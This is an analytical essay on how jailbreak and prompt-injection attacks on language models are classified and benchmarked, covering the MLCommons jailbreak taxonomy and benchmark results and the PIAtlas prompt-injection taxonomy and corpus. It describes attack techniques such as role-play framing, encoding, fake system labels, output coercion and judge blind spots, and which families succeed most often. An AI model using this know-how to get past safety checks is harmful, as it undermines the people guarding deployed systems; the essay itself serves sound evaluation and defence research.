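The categories divide further into the 17 leaves, and a single leaf can include many techniques. For example, the leaf for small character edits includes swapped letters, stray punctuation, odd spacing, accents, look-alike characters and numbers that stand for letters. A benchmark's developers could claim to cover that leaf after testing any one of these.

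Some boundaries are also less clear than the method requires. For instance, look-alike Unicode characters belong to plain perturbations, while invisible ones belong to Encoding Abuse. A labeller could learn that rule but wouldn't guess it from the category names.

The line between plain and transfer perturbations causes a bigger problem because it depends on how somebody produced the text. Maple and colleagues want a prompt's place in the tree to depend only on its observable properties, but under these definitions the same paraphrase would go in one category if a person wrote it and another if a program did. Here the taxonomy mixes search methods with the texts they find. *SoK* (2026) maps several taxonomies onto its own scheme for prompt injections, but it omits the MLCommons leaf for prompt optimisation and search because that leaf describes a search method.

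The published tree also gives each mechanism a prevalence value. According to Maple and colleagues' report on version 1.0, this value reflects the mechanism's relative share of the evidence used to build the taxonomy. It therefore measures how much researchers and practitioners have written about a mechanism, which may be very different from how often attackers use it. A tester who chose attacks in proportion to prevalence would restore the imbalance that MLCommons set out to correct. The values are more useful for finding leaves supported by little evidence.

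### One attack, one leaf

An attacker's prompt might ask a model to play a character in a story, with the harmful part of the request written in a simple code. The one-leaf rule puts this prompt under either role-play or encoding, according to its dominant mechanism, which Maple and colleagues describe as the main way the unsafe request gets past the model's safeguards. The prompt belongs under encoding if the model would have answered the coded request without the story, and under role-play if it would have answered the same request in plain words inside the story.

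A labeller who has only the text can't observe these facts, because they concern a model's behaviour. The answer may also differ between models, since a model that can't read the code won't respond to the encoded part. And sometimes neither technique dominates. Suppose the story and the code each succeed 5% of the time alone, but 40% of the time together. This prompt falls outside the taxonomy because version 0.7 doesn't model mixtures without a clear dominant mechanism, even though a tester would want to find a combination so much stronger than its parts.

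When labellers can pick a winner, the rule makes counting simple. Take a made-up test set of 100 prompts, of which 30 use only role-play, 40 use only encoding and 30 use both. Suppose the labellers decide that role-play is dominant in all 30 mixed prompts. The single-technique prompts succeed 10% of the time and the mixed ones 50%. Role-play then has 60 prompts and 3 + 15 = 18 successes, a rate of 30%, while encoding has 40 prompts and 4 successes, a rate of 10%. Since each prompt counts once, the category rates combine into the overall attack success rate:

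$$\text{ASR} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\text{ASR}_k = 0.6 \times 30\% + 0.4 \times 10\% = 22\%$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of prompts in category $k$ and $N$ is the total. If the mixed prompts counted in both categories, there would be 130 entries for 100 prompts, and the same calculation would give about 28%.

The table does not show that 70 of the prompts contain an encoding and that 30 combine two techniques. It lists a 30% success rate for role-play, but role-play on its own succeeded only 10% of the time. A developer who relied on the table might work on role-play alone when the weakness is to role-play combined with another technique.

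This loss could matter a great deal because FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a jailbreak as usually combining several techniques. Seventeen leaves make 136 possible pairs, and a benchmark could cover every leaf without testing any pair.

### Tiers and variants

Seventeen leaves still allow an unlimited number of prompts, so Maple and colleagues sort the mechanisms into three tiers. MLCommons reports benchmark results only on Tier 1, while Tiers 2 and 3 support wider research and later expansion. A mechanism can therefore appear in the taxonomy, and even in the consortium's experiments, without affecting any model's published grade.

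The team chooses Tier 1 using the taxonomy and evidence from the literature, and tries to balance breadth against quality of implementation. Quality matters because a badly implemented attack makes every model look robust. But prioritising quality might favour attacks that are easy to reproduce over ones that are dangerous.

Each mechanism can take many forms. MLCommons concluded from its trial runs that testers should generate several variants per category and record how they chose them, because an undocumented choice can bias the results.

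Version 1.0 has a more definite procedure. Maple and colleagues tried the documented settings of each attack on about 15 practice prompts, using three models, and kept the settings with the highest success rates. The benchmark therefore uses strong versions of each attack, which is reasonable for a safety test. However, the strongest settings for those three models may not be the strongest for others. When an attack produced a broken prompt, the team replaced that prompt with one from a different attack in the same category. This keeps the category totals steady but can move prompts from one leaf to another.

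### What is out of scope and what is missing

Maple and colleagues exclude multi-turn attacks from the taxonomy because these depend on the conversation's history and on an attacker who adapts, which makes single instances hard to label. They exclude indirect prompt injection because several components interact and the source of the malicious text can be unclear. They also leave out attacks on training, weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure, and schemes that mainly deceive people.

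A benchmark built on the taxonomy can still support valid claims within the limits these exclusions set. If a model resists attacks from all 17 leaves, that is evidence about how it handles single prompts in English, but it doesn't settle how the model behaves in a long conversation or when it reads a hostile web page.

Other attacks are missing even though the taxonomy's stated scope would lead a reader to expect them. The clearest examples are prompts that mix techniques with none dominant. These are single prompts from ordinary users, and only the one-leaf rule excludes them. Maple and colleagues acknowledge this gap and list compound attacks as future work. Translation also counts as a gap, at least by their sixth requirement.

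Adding compound attacks later will be difficult. The team wants to add new leaves without changing earlier classifications, so that results stay comparable between releases. But many prompts now classified as role-play or encoding would fit best under a new leaf for combinations. MLCommons would have to either move them and change the old figures, or leave them in place and have similar attacks under different leaves.

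The taxonomy also omits repeated sampling, because its organising question covers only changes to a prompt. Repeated sampling needs no special access, and the list of excluded attacks doesn't mention it.

Version 1.0 also doesn't test every leaf of the taxonomy. MLCommons says its next priorities include attacks from every branch, auditable code for generating them, periodic revisions of the taxonomy, and an extension to prompts that combine text with images.

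### Who has checked the taxonomy

Evaluation is the last of the eleven stages, but the builders did much of the checking themselves during construction. They reclassified the collected attacks after each revision and scored the taxonomy against their own requirements. The version 0.7 paper has more than 60 authors from universities, AI companies and research institutes, so the categories had to make sense to a fairly varied group.

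These checks can show that people who know the definitions well can find a leaf for every attack in the collection, but not that people outside the project would choose the same leaves. Testing that would require people who had no part in the design to label the same attacks independently, and a measure of their agreement, such as the kappa that Iyer and colleagues calculated. Requiring one leaf per attack is of little use if different labellers pick different leaves.

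For version 1.0, the team adopted the taxonomy unchanged and built attacks for every category, so the categories are concrete enough to use. Maple and colleagues add that a member organisation has reviewed the attack implementations, but that review doesn't establish whether the categories are the right ones.

The comparison in *SoK*, made outside that process, splits the Composition & Ordering family across four of *SoK*'s own families, which cover instructions, commitments, fiction and the form of the text. This suggests that Composition & Ordering holds several rather different kinds of attack, and that a single success rate for the whole family would be hard to interpret. The mismatch doesn't prove that either scheme is wrong, because the two have different purposes.

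## What the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark covers

In October 2026, MLCommons published version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark, the first version to use the taxonomy. Maple and colleagues applied twelve single-turn attacks to 264 seed prompts covering eleven hazards, and tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. They built at least one attack for each of the taxonomy's eight categories but dropped the only attack in one category because of a problem with the judge, so the published results cover seven.

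### Choosing the models and the seed prompts

The team ranked models on Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, by downloads over the previous month and took at most one per vendor in each of two size classes. It considered only models available through one hosting company, and two of the ten it selected became unavailable before testing finished. It left out closed models because it wanted to control who stored its prompts and because the model owners' terms of service might forbid this kind of testing.

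This procedure is easy to repeat, but the results are weak evidence about closed commercial models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each of four frontier models. Its test covers far fewer hazards, since it is limited to help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks.

The seed prompts come from the public practice set of AILuminate, the consortium's ordinary safety benchmark. The team ran about 12,000 practice prompts on twelve models and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two, which it took as evidence that the prompt asked for something harmful. Among these it preferred prompts that most models handled safely, because a jailbreak can only be tested on a prompt that the model handles safely without it. Two people then picked 24 prompts per hazard, favouring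 short, direct requests that would be easy to transform.

The jailbreak benchmark leaves out AILuminate's twelfth hazard, specialised advice on subjects such as medicine and law. A response in that category breaks the rules only if it lacks a disclaimer, and the team reasoned that anyone using a jailbreak is already ignoring disclaimers.

The selection makes the baseline harder to interpret. Every seed prompt drew unsafe responses from at least two of the twelve screening models (16.7% or more), but in the benchmark, the plain prompts about violent crime drew unsafe responses only 1.56% of the time. The screening models may have been weaker, or some of their responses may have been wrongly judged unsafe. Either way, the baseline rates describe only these 264 prompts, not harmful requests in general.

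### The resilience gap

The main measure is the resilience gap, the non-violating rate at baseline minus the non-violating rate under attack:

$$\text{RG} = \text{NVR}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

Overall, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without attacks to 18.65% with them, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Both conditions use the same seeds, models, settings and judge, so the design isolates the effect of the attacks fairly well if the judge is equally accurate in both.

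The gap is only useful alongside the baseline, because it is zero both for a model that answers every harmful request and for one that refuses everything.

The 7.57-point gap is also a net figure, because an attack can turn an unsafe response into a safe one, for instance by garbling the request so badly that the model can't follow it. If that never happened, attacks made 8.5% of the safe responses unsafe. But if attacks made half of the unsafe responses safe, they must have made 14.7% of the safe ones unsafe to leave the same gap. The published averages don't show how many responses changed in each direction.

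Version 0.5 reported a gap of 19.8 points for text models. The models, seeds, attacks and judge all changed between the releases, so the drop to 7.57 is not evidence that models have improved.

### Seven categories and at most eleven leaves

Maple and colleagues don't disclose which of the taxonomy's 17 leaves their twelve attacks belong to, but the attacks must cover between eight and twelve of them. Each attack belongs to exactly one leaf, so they cover at most twelve, and they cover at least eight because there is an attack in each of eight categories.

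The excluded attack was the only one representing Content Framing & Deception, the category for harmful requests surrounded by harmless-looking context. The results therefore don't cover this category.

| | Attacks built | Attacks in the results |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 12 | 11 |
| Families covered | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Categories covered | 8 of 8 (100%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Leaves covered | 8 to 12 of 17 (47% to 71%) | 7 to 11 of 17 (41% to 65%) |

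Counting families doesn't reveal this loss, because the Composition & Ordering family still has an attack that splits a request into fragments.

The exclusion probably also affected the headline figure. Assuming every attack contributes equally to the average, the same models would have shown an overall gap of 7.0 points if the missing attack had succeeded 12% of the time, about as often as the weakest categories. The gap would have been 9.0 points if the attack had succeeded 35.7% of the time, the rate for the most successful category.

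The report gives a rate for each of the seven attack categories and each of the eleven hazards, but not for the 77 combinations of the two. So readers can't tell, for instance, whether role-play was the attack that got models to comply with requests about weapons.

None of these figures applies to longer conversations. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, compared single-turn with multi-turn attacks and found that success rates differed by up to 55 percentage points on one model. Multi-turn attacks succeeded sometimes more often and sometimes less often than single-turn ones, so adding a fixed amount to a single-turn score can't predict the multi-turn score.

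### Which attacks worked

Role-play and template jailbreaks had the highest average success rate, at 35.7%, followed by wrappers and schemas at 32.8%. The overall baseline was 11.1%. Encoding and Unicode tricks, direct overrides and both categories of perturbation were only slightly above it, at 12.0% to 14.9%.

Maple and colleagues suggest that an attack works better when it gives the model an apparently legitimate reason or a structured format to fill in than when it only changes how the request looks. That is plausible, but they also raise another possible explanation for the low rate for encodings. Some of the models may have been safe from these attacks only because they couldn't understand the coded requests, so a more capable model might do worse.

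The results by hazard follow a different pattern. In the table, the rates are percentages and the gaps are percentage points.

| Hazard | Resilience gap | Unsafe at baseline | Unsafe under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56 | 16.67 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65 | 17.85 |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85 | 20.45 |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29 | 16.87 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21 | 14.78 |
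| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06 | 22.66 |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46 | 19.74 |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71 | 21.79 |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71 | 20.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06 | 16.05 |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31 | 17.67 |

The two hazards with the lowest baseline rates have the largest gaps. Maple and colleagues explain that models refuse plain requests about these hazards most often, so an attack has more refusals to overcome. A good score on plain requests about weapons is therefore poor evidence of how a model will respond to disguised ones.

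The baseline samples are small, with 192 responses per hazard (24 seeds on each of eight models). The rate for violent crimes is based on only three unsafe responses. A few more unsafe responses would noticeably change the gap, but they wouldn't account for a difference of 15 points.

### Small and large models

The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. All eight models received the same prompts, so the overall figure of 7.57 implies that the five larger ones had an average gap of about -0.5 points. The difference is large, but Maple and colleagues call it preliminary because they tested so few models. There are two further reasons for caution.

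One of the smaller models, Qwen 2.5 7B, had helped generate the prompts for one of the attacks. The team noticed this after the test and kept both the model and the attack. It calculated that removing the attack could lower Qwen's unsafe rate by at most a tenth of its safe rate, or 6 points if 40% of Qwen's responses were unsafe. Qwen's grade would stay the same. But the team had also used Qwen and two other models to choose the strongest settings for its attacks, and the calculation doesn't correct for that.

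The report counts models with no more than 31 billion parameters as small but lists Gemma 4 31B as large, perhaps because its exact size is slightly over the limit. Its gap was negative, so moving it to the small class would cut that class's average gap from about 21 points to less than 16.

### Models that looked safer under attack

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, so the judge flagged a smaller share of their responses under attack than at baseline. In version 0.5, by contrast, none of the 39 models MLCommons tested did as well under attack as on the ordinary safety test.

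Maple and colleagues offer genuine robustness as one explanation. But robustness alone would produce a gap of about zero, because a model that judged the underlying request equally well in any form would give the same answer each time. The gap can be negative only if the attack made some responses safer.

This could happen if the model fails to understand the attacked prompt and gives an irrelevant reply. That seems less likely to be the main cause here, because all three models are in the larger class and should follow complicated prompts better than the small ones.

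A more likely cause is that the models recognise the attack itself. Developers can train a model to refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak, even if the request inside is harmless. Such a model might answer a plain harmful question but refuse the same question inside a familiar role-play. This would protect against that role-play, though perhaps not against a new one. Testers could check for this by putting harmless requests in the same wrappers and counting refusals. MLCommons says it may in future test refusals of the attack separately from refusals of the harmful request.

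Errors by the judge could also create a negative gap without any change in safety. If an attack makes the model reply in code that the judge fails to decode, the judge marks a violation as safe. The judge might also wrongly flag the model's careful answers to plain prompts but correctly pass its outright refusals of attacked prompts.

Chance may account for some of it. Each model received 264 plain prompts, so an unsafe rate near 11% has a 95% margin of error of nearly four percentage points. MLCommons used 1,200 baseline prompts for text models in version 0.5, and a sample that size would reduce the margin to less than two points. Maple and colleagues say they can't distinguish among the explanations from their results.

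### When the judge fails on one kind of attack

The judge is an ensemble of language models that checks for a refusal, decodes the response if necessary, and gives it two scores from 0 to 2. One score is for treating the harmful behaviour as acceptable and the other is for giving practical help with it. For most hazards, a 2 on either score makes the response a violation, so an attack can count as successful even if the response gives no practical help.

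To calibrate the judge, the team compared it with human labels on 859 responses. Nine people independently labelled the first 40, with a reliability of 0.88 on the final verdict, but only 0.54 on acceptance and 0.63 on practical help. One person labelled the other 819. The good agreement on the first 40 gives some confidence in that person's labels, but nobody has measured how often other reviewers would disagree with them.

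The labelled responses came from ten attacks, and the team added two more attacks to the benchmark after freezing the labelled set. One of the twelve was later excluded, so the results include one or two attacks for which nobody had checked the judge against human labels.

The report gives only overall error rates for the attacks it did check, although MLCommons itself warned in February that overall figures "can mask systematic blind spots" and recommended examining the judge separately for each attack family. If the ten attacks produced equal numbers of violations, the judge could miss 10% of the violations from nine of them and 74% from the tenth, and still have the published overall miss rate of 16.4%.

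If the tenth attack succeeded 40% of the time, the judge would catch about a quarter of those successes and, ignoring false alarms, record a rate of 10.4%. That is below the benchmark's baseline of 11.08%. The attack would look harmless, and its leaf would still count as covered even though the test could barely detect failures there. This gap in coverage is worse than leaving the leaf out, because an omitted leaf can at least be listed as untested.

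The team caught one such problem, which is why Content Framing & Deception is missing from the results. A less obvious failure would appear as a low success rate. Encodings are worth checking for this because their success rates are low and the judge may need to decode the replies.

False alarms can distort the results in the other direction. The judge's false-alarm rate was 37.9% on the human-labelled responses but must have been far lower across the full run. If attacks lead models to write more of the long, ambiguous but harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags, part of the measured gap comes from the judge's errors. For example, if 40% of the attacked responses about violent crime were of this kind, false alarms at 37.9% would alone produce an unsafe rate of about 15%, close to the measured 16.67%. There is no evidence that the share was so high, but the published figures don't rule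 it out. If the judge had erred at the same rates in both conditions, its errors would have shrunk the gap instead.

MLCommons hopes to reduce the effect of the judge's errors by grading each model on the ratio of its unsafe rate to a reference model's. This works badly for false alarms, because they add a similar amount to both rates and so pull the ratio towards one. Suppose the true unsafe rate is 5% for the reference model and 20% for another model, while the judge flags 5% of safe responses and misses 16.4% of violations. The measured rates would be 8.9% and 20.7%. The second model would seem 2.3 times as unsafe as the reference, rather than four times, and would be graded Fair instead of Poor.

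### The secret attack set

MLCommons withholds the attack names, the attacked prompts, the code that generates those prompts, and the judge's models and instructions. It publishes the taxonomy, the scoring rules, the judge's overall error rates, and the combined results.

One reason for secrecy is overfitting. Developers who know the exact test can train a model to refuse those prompts, or tune its answers to satisfy the judge, and improve the score without making the model safer in general. The other reason is misuse. A published set of working attacks would save criminals effort, and the danger is greater with open-weight models because their developers can't fix copies people have already downloaded.

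Both reasons are good, but the protection against overfitting is incomplete because the plain seeds come from a public set that developers may have trained on. A model that had learned to refuse those exact prompts would have an artificially low baseline rate and, if the attacks still worked, an artificially large gap. MLCommons plans to take future seeds from its private set.

*JailbreakBench* (2024), by contrast, archives its attack texts so that other researchers can reproduce results and develop defences faster. Anyone can inspect such an archive and decide which attack families it covers. For the MLCommons benchmark, outsiders can only narrow the coverage to the range of 8 to 12 leaves worked out above. They can't check whether the team put an attack in the right leaf or implemented it well enough for a low success rate to be meaningful.

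The consortium keeps the prompts, responses, human labels and scoring records, and will give authorised auditors and trusted researchers controlled access to them. The member organisation reviewed the attack code under this arrangement. That is better than no outside review, but a member is not fully independent.

MLCommons also hasn't published per-model results for each hazard and attack category, mainly because it can't yet give them a margin of error that includes the judge's mistakes. Withholding them is sensible given the problems described above.

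It is less clear why MLCommons doesn't publish the number of attacks in each leaf. The leaves' names and definitions are already public, and many leaves contain several techniques, so a count would usually reveal little about the attack used. If a leaf is so narrow that its name would identify the attack, MLCommons could combine its count with that of a neighbouring leaf. With these counts, readers would know much more precisely how much of the taxonomy the benchmark tests.

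## Prompt injections classified by how their text is built

PIAtlas covers both direct prompt injections, which the attacker types in as a user, and indirect ones, which reach the model through an email, a web page or other outside content. The MLCommons taxonomy excludes indirect injections. Stavros Damianakis and Konstantinos Psounis of the University of Southern California published PIAtlas in October 2026 in *SoK*, along with a large collection of injections and labels for several thousand of them.

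They find that the agent benchmarks researchers commonly use to evaluate defences cover only two to four of the taxonomy's six classes. The gaps are real, but the exact counts depend on a threshold that treats small and large benchmarks differently. They also find that attackers in a competition used a different mix of classes from the benchmarks, though the evidence for this difference is much stronger for some classes than for others.

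### Six decisions and six classes

PIAtlas classifies an injection only by how the attacker built its text. It does not consider the attacker's goal, the search method or the delivery (where the attacker puts the text and how they hide it from human readers). The same wording therefore gets the same label whether it appears in an email, on a web page or inside an image.

Damianakis and Psounis derive the classes by holding the attacker's request fixed, such as a request that an email assistant forward some meeting notes. They then ask what else in the text the attacker could change to make the model comply. To answer this, they describe a model's handling of an instruction as six decisions, each of which depends on a different part of the text.

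| The model's decision | Class | What the attacker does | A defence aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the text | Obfuscation | Keeps the meaning but changes the form, for example by encoding, translating or rewording it | Decode text before checking it |
| Attribute it to a source | Structural spoofing | Imitates the format of something trusted, such as a tool's output or an earlier turn of the conversation | Mark off data from instructions |
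| Recognise and rank the instruction | Instruction manipulation | Gives a command, claims that it outranks earlier ones, or slips it into the user's task | Train the model to respect the priority of instructions |
| Weigh the reasons to comply | Social engineering | Appeals to authority, urgency, sympathy and the like | Verify authority outside the prompt |
| Judge the request in its situation | Scenario framing | Gives the model a new role or puts it in a story, game or simulation | Train the model to behave the same in any frame |
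| Choose the form of the response | Output coercion | Dictates how the answer starts or looks, or forbids a refusal | Check the output |

The six decisions are a simplified description of behaviour, and nobody has located them inside a model. Damianakis and Psounis support the division by writing one request in six ways, changing a single part each time. This shows that an attacker can vary the parts separately, but not that a model processes them separately. Damianakis and Psounis call six a heuristic number and say social engineering could also reasonably be merged with scenario framing. They also say that no category in 44 earlier schemes needed a seventh class.

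Unlike the other five classes, instruction manipulation includes plain commands with no trick. Every injection contains a request, so nearly every injection belongs to this class, including 99.2% of the labelled benchmark templates. A benchmark made up entirely of plain commands would cover one class out of six, so a benchmark that covers two has tested only one way of making a command more persuasive or harder to detect.

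### Techniques, sub-techniques and borderline cases

The six classes contain 34 techniques. Obfuscation has eight, instruction manipulation and social engineering have seven each, structural spoofing has five, scenario framing has four, and output coercion has three. The techniques within each class are separated by a single criterion. For example, social engineering techniques differ in the principle of persuasion they use, and scenario framing techniques differ in which part of the situation the attacker replaces.

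A trick counts as a technique if it is visible in the text and changes the part its class covers without changing the request, the delivery or the search method. It must also act on the model itself, so a note meant to fool only a separate content filter doesn't count, and it must not fall under an existing technique. The taxonomy's lowest level contains 131 sub-techniques, which are recognisable forms of the techniques, such as a particular kind of cipher. A sub-technique needs only one public source.

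The benchmark records are labelled by technique and not by sub-technique, so it is unknown how many of the 131 leaves the benchmarks cover. Together, the benchmarks cover 33 of the 34 techniques (97%), but a technique counts as covered even if it appears in only one template of one benchmark.

PIAtlas labels stretches of text instead of whole attacks, and an attack receives the labels of all its parts. A role-play with an encoded request is labelled as both scenario framing and obfuscation, whereas a labeller using the MLCommons taxonomy would have to choose one.

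Two classes can seem to fit the same words, so the taxonomy includes rules for the common cases. A claim of authority in ordinary prose is social engineering, but a fake system label that implies the same authority is structural spoofing. White text on a white page counts as a delivery method because the model receives ordinary words. Invisible characters that reach the model count as obfuscation.

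Like the audit by Iyer and colleagues, PIAtlas classifies GCG's suffixes as obfuscation, although the suffixes don't disguise the request. Damianakis and Psounis note that GCG searches for a suffix that forces the model to begin its answer by agreeing, which sounds more like output coercion. A labeller who sees only the text can't tell that the suffix was chosen for this purpose.

### When the classes could change

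The taxonomy would gain a seventh class only for attacks that change a part of the text no existing class covers and that can't be described as a technique of an existing class. The attacks must also recur in at least three independent public sources or incidents, and a distinct kind of defence must target them. Two classes would merge if models turned out to handle the parts of the text that both classes change in one decision, or if every technique in one class could move to the other and still work in the same way.

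Having these rules in writing is useful, but the condition about defences is odd because, read literally, it excludes any new kind of attack that nobody yet knows how to defend against. Testers would most want a taxonomy to include those attacks. The first condition for merging is also hard to apply, since the paper proposes no experiment that would show whether a model makes one decision or two.

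The paper argues that several proposed additions already fit its six classes. It classifies gradual escalation over a long conversation as social engineering, because each step relies on the model's earlier agreement, and treats the sequence of turns as delivery. This is reasonable, but it makes it easier to defend the claim that six classes are enough. If an attack works because of the length of the conversation or the position of the text, the taxonomy leaves that feature out of scope, so it needs no new class.

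### A corpus of 444,498 instructions

PICorpus, the collection behind the taxonomy, merges twenty public datasets released between January 2022 and May 2026. All of them carry the MIT licence, which allows redistribution. Removing 423,876 exact duplicates from the original 868,374 records left 444,498.

The size of the corpus is a poor measure of its variety, because about 94% of it comes from public competitions and games. Two collections from the security company Lakera supply 221,900 records, the email competition LLMail-Inject supplies 148,514, and a capture-the-flag contest supplies 47,682. AgentDojo contributes 46 records and InjecAgent 62. The paper acknowledges that some competition entries aren't attacks, and removing exact duplicates doesn't remove entries that differ by a single character.

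The labels cover 8,663 attack templates, in which a placeholder replaces the attacker's request where it could be separated from the rest of the attack. The curated part contains all 4,663 templates from thirteen benchmarks. The adaptive part is a random sample of 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, whose participants adapted their attacks.

Even the curated templates include many near-duplicates. Agent Security Bench (ASB), a benchmark for agents, supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 templates (43%), all made by combining five wrappers with 400 tool names. Any average over the curated templates is therefore heavily weighted towards those five wrappers.

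### One author as the human reference

Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the records one at a time, choosing from the list of techniques and quoting the words that justified each choice. More than 99.5% of the quotations appear word for word in the records. When the model labelled 64 records twice, the two sets of labels were almost identical.

Damianakis then labelled 300 records without seeing the model's labels or the name of the source. The authors compare the two sets of labels with a score called micro-F1:

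$$\text{micro-F1} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here TP is the number of labels that the model and the human both gave, FP the number only the model gave, and FN the number only the human gave. A score of 1 means that the labels are identical. The score was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. The published counts give a class score of about 0.96 even without instruction manipulation, which could inflate the score because both labellers assign it almost every time.

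Agreement on complete sets of labels was lower. The model and Damianakis chose the same set of classes for 87.3% of records but the same set of techniques for only 56%. The class labels are reliable enough for comparing benchmarks, but results about a single technique should be interpreted more cautiously.

PIAtlas's human labeller worked blind, which was a better check than having two experts review a model's suggestions, as Iyer and colleagues did. But there was only one labeller, who also helped design the taxonomy. The agreement between the labeller and the model shows that the model applies the written rules much as one of the taxonomy's designers does. Damianakis and Psounis say they can't measure agreement between people, so it is unknown whether an outsider using the same rules would choose the same classes.

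### Which classes the benchmarks exercise

The paper counts a class as covered if at least 5% of a benchmark's templates use it. By this rule, AgentDojo covers four of the six classes and InjecAgent covers two. Both use instruction manipulation and structural spoofing. AgentDojo also uses social engineering, which appears in 89% of its templates, and a little obfuscation.

This is useful because the audit by Iyer and colleagues placed the two benchmarks in the same two cells. Both deliver their attacks through outside content, so a table with a column for indirect injection can't distinguish them. PIAtlas shows that a defence could do well on InjecAgent without being tested on an injection that gives the model a reason to comply.

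ASB covers two classes, and AgentDyn, a newer agent benchmark, covers four. None of these four agent benchmarks has a template that uses scenario framing. Only two sources cover all six classes with real injections: CyberSecEval, a cybersecurity test suite with 154 labelled templates, and a set of 20 templates from an early paper on indirect injection. A benchmark called Agent-SafetyBench also covers all six, but 20 of its 24 templates are jailbreaks, and its four injections use only instruction manipulation.

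*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares injection benchmarks on nine dimensions of its own and warns that testing a defence on one benchmark doesn't necessarily establish broad coverage.

### What the 5% threshold hides

With a five per cent threshold, covering a class takes two of AgentDojo's 36 templates but 100 of ASB's 2,000. A class with 99 varied templates in ASB would therefore not count as covered, although a tester would learn far more from those than from two in AgentDojo.

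In the published results, AgentDojo gets credit for obfuscation because about three of its templates write the arguments for a tool as data, while BrowseSafe, a benchmark for browser agents, gets no credit for a class that appears in about 50 of its 1,079 templates. The threshold also means that a benchmark can lose credit for a class by growing. Adding 30 templates without obfuscation to AgentDojo would lower the share that use it from 8% to below 5%.

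The table shows how coverage changes under two other rules, using the published percentages. PIArena is a general platform for testing injections.

| Benchmark | Templates | At least one template | At least 5% | At least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 36 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| AgentDyn | 11 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| ASB | 2,000 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
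| BrowseSafe | 1,079 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| PIArena | 495 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| CyberSecEval | 154 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

BrowseSafe covers four to six classes depending on the rule, so its score of five depends as much on the threshold as on the benchmark. The four agent benchmarks discussed above are a little more stable. None exceeds four classes under any of these rules, and the absence of scenario framing doesn't depend on the threshold.

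A minimum number of distinct templates would be a better test of coverage than a percentage. Damianakis and Psounis recommend something close to this, that benchmarks include "several distinct templates" for every class. ASB has 800 templates with structural spoofing, but they use only two distinct wrappers, each repeated with 400 tool names. If the rule required five distinct wrappers, ASB would not count as covering structural spoofing.

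The paper also recommends publishing, for every benchmark, the share of templates in each class. This would take little effort and be more informative than a score out of six. Adding the raw counts would be better still, and researchers who run only some of a benchmark's attacks should publish the figures for those attacks.

### Competition attackers used a different mix

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) released the entries from a competition to hijack a simulated email assistant. The assistant's defences included classifiers that scan for injections and a method of marking untrusted text, and participants could revise their attacks after seeing the results. Damianakis and Psounis compare 4,000 of these entries with the curated templates.

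Obfuscation appears in 5% of the curated templates and 69% of the competition templates. Structural spoofing and social engineering are also more common in the competition templates (76% versus 35% and 67% versus 29%), while scenario framing is less common (4% versus 14%). Correcting for the model's labelling errors lowers the competition figures for obfuscation to 63% and social engineering to 59%, but doesn't reverse any of these differences.

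The curated average, however, depends on which benchmarks it includes. The two middle columns below show the average recalculated from the published shares, first without ASB and then without BrowseSafe. All figures are percentages of templates, and the recalculated ones are approximate.

| Class | All curated | Without ASB | Without BrowseSafe | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
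| Structural spoofing | 35 | 32 | 36 | 76 |
| Obfuscation | 5 | 9 | 6 | 69 |
| Social engineering | 29 | 52 | 14 | 67 |
| Scenario framing | 14 | 24 | 2 | 4 |
| Output coercion | 8 | 15 | 9 | 12 |

The results for obfuscation and structural spoofing easily hold under both changes. Social engineering was probably more common in the competition too, but the size of the gap is very uncertain because the curated share can be 14% or 52%. The result for scenario framing depends on BrowseSafe, which supplies nearly nine-tenths of the curated templates in that class. Without it, the competition has the higher share.

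Competition attackers also combined more classes, with 77% of their templates using three or more, compared with 23% of the curated templates. The paper's conclusion that attacks usually draw on only one or two classes is based on the curated templates. It holds for attacks written by benchmark developers, but apparently not for those written by people trying to get past a defence. The competition result also counts against the one-leaf rule in the MLCommons taxonomy, at least for injections, because most of these attacks would lose two or more labels under that rule.

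### Popular attacks are not necessarily successful ones

None of this shows which classes work best, because nearly all of the attempts failed. Damianakis and Psounis put the success rate at about 2% across the email competition and the capture-the-flag contest combined. In the email competition alone, 2,027 of 148,514 distinct submissions (1.4%) succeeded.

With so few successes, a class can be very popular and still work badly. Suppose that 69% of all submissions used obfuscation and succeeded 1% of the time, while the others succeeded 2.3% of the time. The overall rate would be

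$$0.69 \times 1\% + 0.31 \times 2.3\% \approx 1.4\%$$

This matches the real rate, even though obfuscation in the example does less than half as well as the alternatives. The opposite could equally be true. The organisers released data on which submissions succeeded, so readers could calculate each class's success rate, but the paper reports only how often each class appears. *AutoPI* (2026) does count classes among successful injections, and finds that the attacker with the widest range doesn't always break the most scenarios.

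The competition's setting may also explain part of the difference. All the attacks targeted one email assistant, where imitating the boundary between two emails is an obvious tactic. It might be much less common in attacks on a coding agent. The analysis pools all the scenarios and defences, so it isn't clear whether participants turned to obfuscation because of a particular defence or would have used it anyway. Comparing the classes under each defence would help to settle this.

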